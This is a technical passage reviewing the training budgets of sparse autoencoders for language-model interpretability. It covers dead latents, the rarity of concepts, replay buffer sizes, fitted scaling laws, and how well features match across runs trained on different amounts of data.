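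The probing scores show that stopping early could have been misleading. Gao and colleagues tested whether single latents could predict the labels in 61 yes-or-no datasets, covering properties such as sentiment or the language of a text. For the 16-million-latent SAE, the probe features began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the run. The scores improved throughout training, although the training loss doesn't use the labels. This suggests that the early plateau Goodfire found at much smaller widths doesn't occur in SAEs of this size, at least not at the same number of tokens. The two tests also used different models and optimizer settings.

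### How dead latents waste a budget

A dead latent takes up memory, and the encoder still computes its value for every token. In the 16-million-latent SAE, only 7 percent of latents were dead at the end of training. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained at Anthropic, about 2 percent were dead at 1 million latents, 35 percent at 4 million and 65 percent at 34 million. The largest Anthropic SAE was twice as wide as the 16-million-latent SAE but had fewer live latents, about 12 million compared with 15.6 million. From 4 to 34 million latents, the width rose eightfold but the number of live latents rose only about fourfold.

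Gao and colleagues credit their low share of dead latents mainly to the auxiliary loss and to initializing the encoder to match the decoder. When a latent's encoder and decoder directions match, it responds from the start of training to activations that resemble its output, so the main loss can improve it. A random encoder direction would have no connection to what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

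They tested the measures on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, 32 of them active. With either or both measures, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell, so a short run can end with many dead latents that longer training would have revived. Matching the directions also lowered the reconstruction error substantially. At large scale, the auxiliary loss very occasionally produces an invalid number, and the trainer has to set that loss to zero at those steps to keep the run from collapsing.

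The two SAEs also differ in language model, layer, sparsity method and stopping rule, so these measures may not account for the whole gap between 7 and 65 percent. The GPT-2 small experiment is better evidence of their effect, because the team changed only the measures.

Both teams call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, a cutoff that can also misclassify working latents at this scale. A latent that activates independently, on average once in 12 million tokens, has a 43 percent chance of not activating in 10 million. Some of Anthropic's "dead" latents may therefore represent rare concepts. During training, the auxiliary loss also pushes latents classed as dead toward the remaining error. Gao and colleagues note that one activation in 10 million tokens is therefore "in some sense the minimum density" for their latents, although the small weight of the auxiliary loss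 may allow rarer ones.

### Why rare concepts need so many latents

Templeton and colleagues had direct evidence that even 34 million latents were too few. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60 percent. To see which concepts were missing, they chose 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name, they took the five most active latents, asked Sonnet to describe what activated them, and had a person judge whether any description specifically matched the concept.

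Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often its name appeared in the training data. In all three SAEs, the chance was even when this frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the widest SAE, that is about once in 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided.

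Their rarity argument rests on this pattern. If it continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens gets its own latent only in an SAE with about a billion live latents. They suggest that Zipf's law may explain the pattern. Under this law, the n-th most common item in a collection is about n times rarer than the most common one, so an SAE that covers the N most common concepts would include concepts with frequencies down to about 1/N.

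The data requirement also grows with the number of latents, N. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the tokens required are proportional to N. Compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so it grows as N². Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times the compute, if the share of dead latents stayed the same. The convergence law of Gao and colleagues gives a factor of about 1,500. The two estimates can differ because common features account for much of the reconstruction error, so the loss may level off well before the rarest latents have had enough examples. A concept that appears once per billion tokens would occur only about 40 times even in the 40 billion tokens of the GPT-4 run.

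Templeton and colleagues conclude that finding all the features in all layers would probably take much more compute than training the language model itself. A rough calculation for one layer makes this plausible. Anthropic has not disclosed Sonnet's size, but a commenter in the forum thread *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* guessed that it is close to Llama-70B, whose activations have about 8,200 entries. Training a billion-latent SAE on such a model would take 2dD ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs per token, even if it fully exploited sparsity, while training a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 4.2 × 10¹¹. The SAE's training compute would therefore exceed the model's total after only about a fortieth as many tokens.

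The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Each concept needs its own latent. Templeton and colleagues give a counterexample: latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.
- The pattern holds far beyond the measured range. The evidence ends at 12 million live latents, and a billion is more than 80 times as many.
- Frequency in the SAE's training data is the cause. That data closely resembled Sonnet's own training data, so the missing concepts may be ones that Sonnet itself represents poorly.
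- The names are a good measure of frequency. The team searched for single words, which counts "lead" the verb as well as lead the metal.
- The language model has that many features. The same commenter's rough guesses for Sonnet range from 8.5 million to 500 million, depending on the reasoning. If they are right, most of a billion latents would have nothing new to represent.

The last assumption seems the weakest, because nobody knows how many features there are. Even if it is wrong, a researcher who doesn't find a latent for a rare concept still can't infer that the model lacks the concept.

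An SAE can also be trained on a narrow domain, where that domain's terms are more frequent. Suppose medical text makes up a thousandth of general text, and a term that occurs only in medical text appears once in a billion tokens of general text. It then appears once in a million tokens of medical text. By the same rule, an SAE trained on medical text would need about a million live latents to represent it. Width and training tokens would both fall by a factor of 1,000, so compute would fall by a factor of a million.

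This is a good answer for someone who knows what to look for. It is less helpful for finding features nobody anticipated, which Templeton and colleagues consider one of the main advantages of SAEs over methods that start from labelled examples. It also doesn't help if the language model never learned the concept. For broad coverage, they call for SAEs that need less compute because they send each activation through only part of their own network, or for training methods that learn rare features from fewer examples.

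### The budgets of large released suites

Google DeepMind used its compute to train many SAEs instead of one very wide one. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for selected layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. OpenAI's 2025 SAE on GPT-4o has only 2.1 million latents but a listed budget of 136 billion tokens.

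| SAE | Width | Token budget | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 500 million | 7,600 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, narrowest | 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, widest | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 15,300 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 16.8 million | 40 billion | 2,400 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | 2.1 million | 136 billion | 65,000 |

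The widest Gemma Scope SAEs are 64 times as wide as the narrowest but were trained on only four times as many tokens. By the exponents of Gao and colleagues, they would need 12 to 15 times as many tokens to be equally close to convergence. If 4 billion tokens were only just enough for the narrowest SAEs, the widest would have needed around 50 to 60 billion. The widest may still have converged, because the narrowest may have needed far fewer than 4 billion. But researchers who compare widths within the suite should expect the wider SAEs to be less fully trained.

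Lieberum and colleagues put the total compute at over 20 percent of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so a fifth of its compute is about 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs, or more than 50,000 times one SAEBench run at width 16,384. At the speed and rent assumed earlier for an RTX 3090, that much compute would cost about $80,000. Google DeepMind (2024) gives the total as about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. A single SAE still took fairly little compute. At the reported 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096, an SAE with 131,000 latents can train on 8 billion tokens in about a day on eight TPUv3 chips, which are Google's AI processors.

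Storage was a larger obstacle. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations at 32 bits per number, including about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens at each site in Gemma 2 9B. By their calculation, keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. At public rental prices, however, storage becomes more expensive after a little over two days. Storing 100 tebibytes costs about $87 a day at the S3 rate used earlier, while running 8 billion tokens through a 9-billion-parameter model on rented RTX 3090s costs about $180. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that the exact numbers depend on the infrastructure. They also wanted to retrain SAEs at will and try new sparsity levels, which favours keeping the data.

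The successor suite covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, almost five times as much as for the previous suite, and over a trillion trained parameters. The widest SAEs again have about a million latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the added difficulty to models that reconstruct several layers at once. With ordinary matrix multiplication, their compute grows with the square of the number of layers, because latents at one layer contribute to the reconstruction of others. A variant of the sparse computation that Gao and colleagues used makes compute grow roughly linearly, but the number of weights still grows with the square.

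McDougall and colleagues also saved training by starting from existing SAEs. They built the multi-layer models from single-layer ones, leaving out latents that duplicated ones already chosen, and trained them further. In one such model, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that much of the learning had already happened in the single-layer SAEs. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, they finetuned the existing SAEs on conversations instead of training new ones. A fair comparison with an SAE trained from scratch therefore has to count the tokens used in the earlier runs as well as in these later stages.

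## How many different activations are needed: 96 runs on Llama-3.1 8B

Trainers could store far less data if an SAE learned as much from repeated activations as from new ones. Koriagin and colleagues tested this by fixing the token budget and varying the number of different activations. For example, a run of 1.28 billion tokens can pass once over 1.28 billion activations or 64 times over 20 million. Both options make the same number of weight updates, so apart from chance, any difference in their results comes from the number of different activations.

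The activations came from the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, as it processed web text from the FineWeb dataset. All SAEs in the main experiment used BatchTopK with an average of 32 active latents per token. The 96 runs covered every combination of three token budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion), four widths (16k, 32k, 64k and 128k latents) and eight amounts of unique activations, ranging from 1/128 of the token budget to the full budget. With batches of 4,096, the three budgets gave 31,250, 156,250 and 312,500 weight updates.

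Koriagin and colleagues measured explained variance on a million tokens that were not in any of the training data. This matters because an SAE trained for 128 passes over a small set of activations could fit that set well and still do badly on new text.

### Where explained variance levels off

Enlarging the buffer (the stored set of different activations that the trainer replays) raised explained variance a lot when the buffer was small, but less as it grew. With a budget of 128 million tokens and a width of 16k, explained variance rose from 0.580 with 1 million different activations to 0.639 with 128 million.

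Koriagin and colleagues count a buffer as large enough if its score is within 0.005 of the best score on the same curve. They report the interval from the smallest tested buffer that qualifies to the next larger one tested. If a curve rises smoothly, it crosses the threshold slightly below this interval, between the largest tested buffer that doesn't qualify and the smallest that does. Each cell below gives the best explained variance on a curve, followed by the interval.

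| Width | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.6393 (8–16 million) | 0.6522 (20–40 million) | 0.6530 (20–40 million) |
| 32k | 0.6610 (16–32 million) | 0.6803 (40–80 million) | 0.6810 (40–80 million) |
| 64k | 0.6648 (16–32 million) | 0.6995 (80–160 million) | 0.7030 (80–160 million) |
| 128k | 0.6730 (16–32 million) | 0.7110 (80–160 million) | 0.7197 (160–320 million) |

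At the largest budget, the required buffer doubles each time the width doubles. The low end of the estimated requirement is about 1,200 different activations per latent at every width. If that ratio held up to 16 million latents, an SAE like the one trained on GPT-4 would need about 20 billion different activations, half of its 40-billion-token budget. This is a long extrapolation, since the widest SAE in the grid has 1/128 as many latents.

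Each Llama activation has 4,096 entries and takes up 8 KiB at 16 bits per number. Storing 1.28 billion of them takes 9.54 TiB, while the 20 million that suffice at width 16k take 152.6 GiB, a 64th as much. At width 128k, the recommended buffer of 160 million activations takes 1.19 TiB, an eighth of the full amount. The trainer still reads 1.28 billion activations in total, so replay doesn't lower the disk speed that training requires. But 152.6 GiB fits in the main memory of a large server, so at width 16k the trainer can read activations from memory instead of disk.

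These savings are relative to storing every activation. The SAEBench recipe stores none, so replay saves its users computation instead. Per token, running the first 16 of Llama's 32 layers takes roughly 7 GFLOP, and training an SAE takes 0.8 GFLOP at width 16k or 6.4 at width 128k. With the recommended buffers and the largest budget, replay would reduce total compute by a factor of about 8.5 at the narrowest width and 1.8 at the widest. Koriagin and colleagues give the general formula for this ratio but did not measure running times.

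They also conclude that the buffer need not grow with the training budget. The evidence comes from widths 16k, 32k and 64k, where the interval is the same at 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens. But at width 128k, the required buffer rose from 16 million to 80 million to 160 million activations as the budget grew, exactly an eighth of the budget each time. The grid doesn't show whether 160 million activations would still be enough for a 128k SAE in a longer run.

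### What a small buffer can miss

The argument for a minimum buffer size starts from the coverage formula. If a feature has frequency p, the probability that a buffer of U activations doesn't contain it is (1 − p)^U. The table applies this formula to the buffers recommended at the smallest and largest widths, and to a run of 1.28 billion tokens without replay.

| Feature occurs once in | 20 million activations | 160 million activations | 1.28 billion activations |
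|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 million tokens | 14% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 100 million tokens | 82% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 1 billion tokens | 98% | 85% | 28% |

The buffer needs about 4.6/p activations to have a 99 percent chance of including a feature of frequency p at least once. Replay can't make up for a smaller buffer. If a feature occurs once in 100 million tokens, a run of 1.28 billion fresh activations would contain about 13 examples of it. With 64 passes over 20 million activations, the SAE would also train on the feature about 13 times on average, but 82 percent of buffers would not contain it at all, and most of the others would contain a single example, repeated 64 times. The SAE cannot use one example to separate the feature from everything else in that text.

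Real text makes the problem worse because rare features come in clusters. An obscure surname may appear ten times in one article and nowhere else. Suppose a feature occurs once in a million tokens on average, but always ten times in the same text. A buffer of 20 million activations would contain two such texts on average, with a 14 percent chance of containing none. If the occurrences were independent, the chance of missing the feature would be practically zero.

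However, missing features probably don't explain where the plateaus in this experiment fall. If the frequency rule of Templeton and colleagues applies at width 16k, the rarest concepts with their own latents occur about once in 16,000 tokens. A buffer of 20 million activations contains around 1,200 examples of each, and even a buffer of 1 million contains about 60, so hardly any would be missing. Yet the smallest buffer lost 0.059 of explained variance. The SAE more likely had too few different examples to fit each latent well. This would also explain why the required buffer grows in proportion to width, because a wider SAE has latents for rarer concepts and needs more text for the same number of examples.

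The coverage calculation is still useful to someone looking for a particular rare feature. A feature present on one token in 100 million has almost no effect on an average over all tokens, so explained variance can't show that it is missing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a related effect among much more frequent latents. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and compared unstable latents, which reappeared in almost no other run, with stable ones, which reappeared in nearly every run. The unstable latents activated less than half as often, and removing them reduced explained variance far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Explained variance can therefore plateau while many latents still depend on the seed.

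### The effective count and the fitted law

Koriagin and colleagues summarise the grid with a formula that converts repeated activations into an equivalent number of new ones. They adapted it from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), a study of repeated text in language model training.

Let N be the token budget and U the number of unique activations. The number of repetitions after the first pass is R = N/U − 1. The formula assumes that the value of another pass declines exponentially, so that after r repetitions it is e^(−r/R*) times the value of new data. R* is the repetition scale, a constant that sets how fast the value declines. Adding up the value from 0 to R repetitions gives R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)), and the first pass counts in full. The effective count is therefore

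N_eff = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

When R is much smaller than R*, the effective count is close to N, and repeated data is nearly as good as new data. When R is much larger than R*, the effective count approaches its upper limit, U(1 + R*).

Muennighoff and colleagues found a repetition scale of about 15 for language models, and up to four passes over the data did almost as well as new text. With one scale for all widths, the SAE grid gives a similar value of 13.7. Koriagin and colleagues got a much better fit by letting the scale shrink as the SAE gets wider. With D in thousands of latents and the activation counts in millions, their fitted law is

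R* = 103.3 × D^(−0.526)

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)

The number 0.760 is the score that an infinitely wide SAE would reach with unlimited data. The second term is the loss from limited width, and the third is the loss from limited data.

Take the narrowest SAE with its recommended buffer at the largest budget, so that D = 16, U = 20 and N = 1,280:

1. The repetition scale is 103.3 × 16^(−0.526) ≈ 24.
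2. The SAE makes 1,280/20 = 64 passes, so R = 63.
3. The effective count is 20 × [1 + 24 × (1 − e^(−63/24))] ≈ 466 million.
4. The width term is 0.085 and the data term is 0.023, so the predicted explained variance is 0.760 − 0.085 − 0.023 ≈ 0.651, after rounding.

By this formula, 64 passes over 20 million activations are equivalent to about 466 million new ones. This prediction is in the right range, since the 20-million buffer scored within 0.005 of 0.653, the best observed score on this curve. More passes could add little, because the limit for this buffer is about 500 million. At width 128k, the repetition scale is only 8, so a buffer can never be equivalent to more than nine times its size in new activations.

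The law also fits the most heavily replayed runs well. For 128 passes over 1 million activations, it gives 0.580, 0.587 and 0.585 at widths 16k, 32k and 64k, and the observed scores are 0.580, 0.587 and 0.586.

The law is worse at choosing a buffer. In the worked example, it predicts 0.660 for a run without replay, although no run on that curve scored above 0.653. The 20-million buffer falls 0.009 short of 0.660, which is more than the 0.005 tolerance that defines the plateau, so the law would lead to a 40-million buffer instead. Koriagin and colleagues report that the fitted interval matches the observed one in six of the twelve combinations of width and budget, and is one step larger in the other six. These mismatches are unsurprising, because the law's typical error, 0.0048, is about as large as the tolerance. Too large a buffer wastes some storage but doesn't harm the SAE. With another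 language model, though, the law could lead to a buffer that is too small.

In a later paper on language models, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) point out that a law of this form cannot represent a run in which repetition does harm, because the effective count can never be lower than U. In their experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that allowed a comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same data. The SAE grid shows no sign of such harm, but it can't rule it out because it has no single-pass runs on small buffers.

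Chai and Xiong also found that when every model trained on the same text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew with the model, the best number barely changed. The shrinking repetition scale in the SAE law may have the same explanation. An SAE of width 16k tolerated 32 passes over 20 million activations, and one of width 32k tolerated 32 passes over 40 million. So wider SAEs clearly need larger buffers, but the grid doesn't show that they tolerate fewer passes when the buffer grows in proportion to width.

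### How a short budget distorts a comparison of widths

After 128 million tokens, the 128k SAE, which has eight times as many latents, leads the 16k SAE by 0.034 in explained variance. The lead grows to 0.059 after 640 million tokens and 0.067 after 1.28 billion, so a researcher who used only the shortest run would measure about half of the advantage found in the longest.

The distortion is larger for some pairs of widths. Going from 32k to 64k latents gains 0.004 at the shortest budget, an amount Koriagin and colleagues treat as negligible, but 0.022 at the longest. A researcher with only the short runs could reasonably but wrongly conclude that nothing beyond 32k latents is worth the money.

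This is because the wider SAE is further from convergence. Doubling the budget from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens raised the best score by 0.0008 at width 16k and by 0.0087 at width 128k. Even the lead of 0.067 is therefore probably too small. The exponents of Gao and colleagues imply that an SAE eight times as wide needs 3.5 to 3.9 times as many tokens to converge, so if 640 million tokens were just enough for the 16k SAE, the 128k SAE would need well over 2 billion.

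A small buffer similarly hides the benefit of a wider SAE. With a budget of 128 million tokens but only 1 million different activations, the 64k SAE scored 0.586, slightly below the 32k SAE's 0.587.

The fitted law misses the effect of a short budget because it adds the loss from limited width to the loss from limited data. For runs without replay, the data term is the same at every width, so the law predicts the same lead for the 128k SAE at every budget. The table compares the best observed scores with the law's predictions for new activations only.

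| Budget | 16k observed | 16k law | 128k observed | 128k law | Observed lead | Lead by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.673 | 0.685 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| 640 million | 0.652 | 0.655 | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.059 | 0.054 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.653 | 0.660 | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.067 | 0.054 |

At the shortest budget, the law predicts too good a score for the wide SAE and too poor a score for the narrow one. At the longest, the errors are reversed. They nearly cancel at 640 million tokens, the middle of the fitted range, so a successful test at that budget is weak support for the law. Koriagin and colleagues fitted the law to the other two budgets and predicted the scores at 640 million with a typical error of 0.0031, but this tested only interpolation. When they fitted it to the three narrower widths and predicted the widest, the predictions were accurate at 1.28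 billion tokens and less accurate at the smaller budgets, where the 128k SAE was undertrained.

They suggest finding the right buffer size with either the fitted law or a pilot sweep, a set of trial runs over several buffer sizes. A pilot sweep can mislead if its runs are too short. At 128 million tokens, it would recommend 16 million activations for the 128k SAE, a tenth of what the SAE needed at 1.28 billion tokens, because training stops before the SAE could have made use of more variety. The pilot sweep should therefore use the full budget, or at least one at which the score has nearly stopped improving, which removes much of the saving.

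### How much the tolerance and the noise matter

The recommended buffers depend on treating a loss of 0.005 as negligible. Koriagin and colleagues repeated the analysis at 640 million tokens with half and twice that tolerance. With the lower tolerance, the required buffer doubled at widths 16k, 32k and 128k, and the storage saving at 128k fell from eightfold to fourfold. With the higher tolerance, the buffer halved at every width except 16k.

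A loss of 0.005 is small compared with the gain from doubling the width (0.017 to 0.028 at the largest budget), but it is six times what the 16k SAE gained from training for twice as long. By the same standard, a researcher who accepts that loss to save storage would also cut the budget from 1.28 billion to 640 million tokens. That would halve the SAE's training compute and lower the best score at widths 16k, 32k and 64k by less than 0.005.

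Each point in the main grid is a single run, and Koriagin and colleagues report no error bars. This matters less for explained variance, which varied little between seeds in two other studies. In an audit of SAEBench, Chanin trained four similar SAEs with three seeds each and found that the seed explained almost none of the variation in this metric. All three seeds ranked the four SAEs in the same order. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.001 across 13 seeds. If the Llama SAEs are similar, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.0014. The differences that make up the main pattern are much larger, at 0.02 to 0.07.

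Koriagin and colleagues also trained 32k SAEs on activations from mathematical text and from Python code, with 640 million tokens each. They found that mathematics needed 80 million different activations and Python needed 40 million. But with a 40-million buffer, the mathematics run missed the cutoff by only 0.0015 and the Python run passed by only 0.0014. Another seed could reverse either result, so these two runs are poor evidence that mathematical text needs a larger buffer than code.

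### Whether the plateau carries over to other scores and settings

Koriagin and colleagues ran SAEBench evaluations on the 24 SAEs of widths 16k to 64k from the 640-million-token runs. Sparse probing hardly changed with buffer size. The automated interpretability score was high throughout, but got close to its best value only at 40 million activations for width 16k and at 160 million for the two wider SAEs. These buffers are two to four times as large as those one would choose based on explained variance. Koriagin and colleagues argue that the remaining gains are small enough to ignore. They are probably right, since "close to its best" here means within 5 percent of a narrow range of scores, and noise in the evaluation could easily change the buffer size at which the score gets that close.

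At widths 32k and 64k, absorption got worse as the buffer grew, even though reconstruction improved. Ghosh and colleagues also found that absorption did not systematically improve with more data. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million, possibly because absorption makes an SAE sparser, so an SAE that trains better may absorb more. If so, neither a larger buffer nor a longer run will fix it, and a researcher who needs general latents should measure absorption directly instead of relying on explained variance.

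Koriagin and colleagues found the flattening in every setting they tried, including layers 5 and 25 of Llama and three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The shape of the fitted curve carried over to these settings with errors below 0.001, but only after they adjusted its level to each new curve. All of these SAEs had 32k latents, so we can't tell from them whether width has the same effect in these settings.

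The effect of sparsity is also mostly untested, because the main grid has only one value of L0. With more active latents per token, each latent would activate on more of the buffer, so a smaller buffer might be enough. In the one relevant comparison, with 32k latents and 640 million tokens, a JumpReLU SAE that ended at about 100 active latents per token needed 40 million activations, the same as the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 32. The tested buffer sizes differ by factors of two, so this comparison could have missed a moderate effect of sparsity.

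Outside researchers would have difficulty checking these results. Koriagin and colleagues supply their explained-variance measurements and scripts for the summary calculations, but not the full code for training, evaluation and fitting, and they don't fully describe how they split the data. Others can recompute the plateaus from the published measurements, as the calculations above do for the law, but they would have to write their own training code to test whether another 96 runs produce the same plateaus.

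## How much data before the same features come back: 5 million tokens against 500 million

An SAE's reconstruction can stop improving while its individual latents are still changing. Koriagin and colleagues found that explained variance levels off once the buffer holds enough different activations, but anyone whose argument relies on a particular latent also needs to know whether it would appear in another run. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and checked whether the same latents appeared in SAEs trained on 500 million.

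They used four variants (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK) and three language models: Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, Pythia-160M at layer 6 and Qwen3-8B at layer 17. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for Gemma and Pythia, and about 65,000 for Qwen. The settings came from SAEBench and the text from FineWeb. Each time the buffer was refilled, the trainer kept a random 1, 5 or 10 percent of the new activations. The reference run kept them all.

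### Pairing the latents of two SAEs

Suppose one SAE has latents A1 and A2, and another has B1 and B2. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose it is 0.9 between A1 and B1, 0.8 between A1 and B2, 0.85 between A2 and B1, and 0.1 between A2 and B2. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm uses each latent only once and maximises the total similarity, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. Their similarities add up to 1.65, compared with 1.0 for the other possible pairing.

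Ghosh and colleagues ran this algorithm separately on the encoder directions and the decoder directions. A latent has a counterpart if both matchings give it the same partner. It counts as shared only if both similarities also exceed 0.7. This stricter rule comes from Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They found that matched latents fall into a high-similarity group and a low-similarity group.

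A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it still allows an angle of about 46 degrees. At that angle, about half of the latent's squared length is perpendicular to its partner. The matching algorithm matters less. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matches with nearest neighbours. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from nearest neighbours to the Hungarian algorithm, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98 percent.

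### Scores that settle early

Loss recovered was close to the reference even at the smallest budget. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents, 80 of them active per token, it was 0.979 after 5 million tokens, 0.985 after both 25 and 50 million, and 0.987 after 500 million. But the unrecovered share fell from 2.1 to 1.3 percent, so the smallest run left about 60 percent more loss unrecovered than the reference.

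As the budget grew, the same SAE's sparse probing score went from 0.732 to 0.787, then to 0.729 and 0.765, which looks more like noise than an effect of data. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also compared budgets across matched configurations. For ReLU on Gemma, they had 12 pairs, from six penalties and two widths. Sparse probing was lower than the reference by 0.018 at 5 million tokens and 0.016 at 25 million, both statistically detectable differences, but the 0.004 gap at 50 million was not detectable. BatchTopK had only four pairs, so finding no detectable difference there is weak evidence that the budgets perform equally well.

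They also tried farthest-point sampling, which aims for variety by repeatedly picking the activation farthest from those already chosen. On Gemma, the 5 million activations it selected had an average norm 29 percent larger than that of the full stream. Reconstruction got worse, but automated interpretability scores were higher than with random sampling in 79 percent of matched comparisons.

Much of that advantage may come from sparsity. With a target of 160 active latents, the 16,384-latent BatchTopK SAE trained on 25 million varied activations used only 110 per token in the evaluation and scored 0.815. Its randomly sampled equivalent used 161 and scored 0.779, while the random run with a target of 80 used 81 and scored 0.833. Linear interpolation between the two random runs gives 0.813 at 110 active latents, close to the varied run's score. At 50 million tokens, the interpolated score is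 0.809 and the varied run's is 0.811. At 5 million, the varied run scores below the interpolated value. For this SAE at least, training on random activations with a lower target would have improved interpretability about as much as choosing varied ones.

### Matches that keep increasing

The latents changed much more with the budget than the scores did. Each cell gives the result at 5, 25 and 50 million tokens.

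| Model and SAE | Latents with a counterpart | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 67%, 80%, 83% | 2.2%, 16.9%, 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 76%, 83%, 85% | 28.4%, 41.1%, 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 66%, 81%, 85% | 1.1%, 8.8%, 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 70%, 79%, 82% | 18.6%, 25.2%, 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 47%, 65%, 69% | 1.7%, 8.4%, 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 74%, 78%, 80% | 23.5%, 29.1%, 32.2% |

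For BatchTopK on Gemma, increasing the budget from 25 to 50 million tokens raised the shared fraction by 12 percentage points but barely changed the loss recovered. A researcher who stopped at 25 million because the loss recovered looked good would have a dictionary in which five out of six latents fail the strict test.

A latent that fails may still have a partial match in the reference. In the BatchTopK SAE for Qwen after 50 million tokens, 73 percent of latents pass at a threshold of 0.3, 49 percent at 0.5, and 18 percent at 0.7. Many latents have moved part of the way toward their counterparts, so the steep rise in the table partly reflects how many have crossed the chosen threshold.

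Latents that are partly similar can still have different interpretations. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the 5-million-token SAE activated on medical words, particularly about cancer, while the matching latent activated on mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair above 0.8, both activated on comparative adjectives and adverbs. Ghosh and colleagues picked one pair to represent each range, so these examples can't show how often interpretations differ at a given similarity.

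### The theorem and its doubtful conditions

The proof by Ghosh and colleagues that partial and full data lead to the same latents needs four conditions:

1. Both runs have the same objective, architecture, preprocessing and loss weights, and give each kind of activation the same weight.
2. With enough data, the average loss on the sample approaches the average loss on all possible activations, for every setting of the weights.
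3. As the data grows, the optimizer gets close to the best possible setting for its sample.
4. All the best settings contain the same latents, apart from their order, and any other set of latents is clearly worse.

The first condition holds for random sampling but not for farthest-point sampling, which gives long activations extra weight. The second is a fairly ordinary assumption about large samples. The third and fourth are much more doubtful. An SAE's loss has many local optima (settings that no small change can improve), and Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to them. The fourth condition fails whenever several dictionaries fit the activations equally well.

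The four conditions don't specify the starting weights. If they all held, two SAEs with different seeds would also approach the same latents, because both would approach the one best dictionary. SAEs with different seeds still disagree after billions of tokens, so either a condition fails or SAEs need more data than anyone has tried. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't help a researcher choose between 50 and 500 million tokens.

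### How many updates the short runs made

Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps the same across budgets and used each selected activation once. These can't both be true with the batch size of 2,048 that they list for all configurations. The reference run has about 244,000 steps, but 5 million activations used once are enough for only about 2,400.

A run of 2,400 steps would end with the sparsity penalty at about half strength, because the listed setup raises the penalty to full strength over 5,000 steps. The reported sparsity makes this unlikely. In the reference runs with 16,384 latents, lowering the ReLU penalty from 0.06 to 0.03 raises L0, the number of active latents per token, from 84 to 271. A 5-million-token run with a target penalty of 0.06 that stopped halfway through the increase should therefore have an L0 of around 270, but its L0 was 83. At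 all six penalties, the L0 of the 5-million-token run was within 10 percent of the reference at this width.

The remaining explanations are that the trainer repeated the small set of activations about 100 times, or that it shortened the setup phase along with the run. The step count in a training log would show which happened. If the trainer repeated the activations, the study measures the effect of more varied data, as the replay experiments on Llama did, and a smaller token budget does not reduce the computation needed to train the SAE. If it shortened the runs, training the SAE took only a hundredth of the computation, but the low match rate could be due to too few updates rather than too little data.

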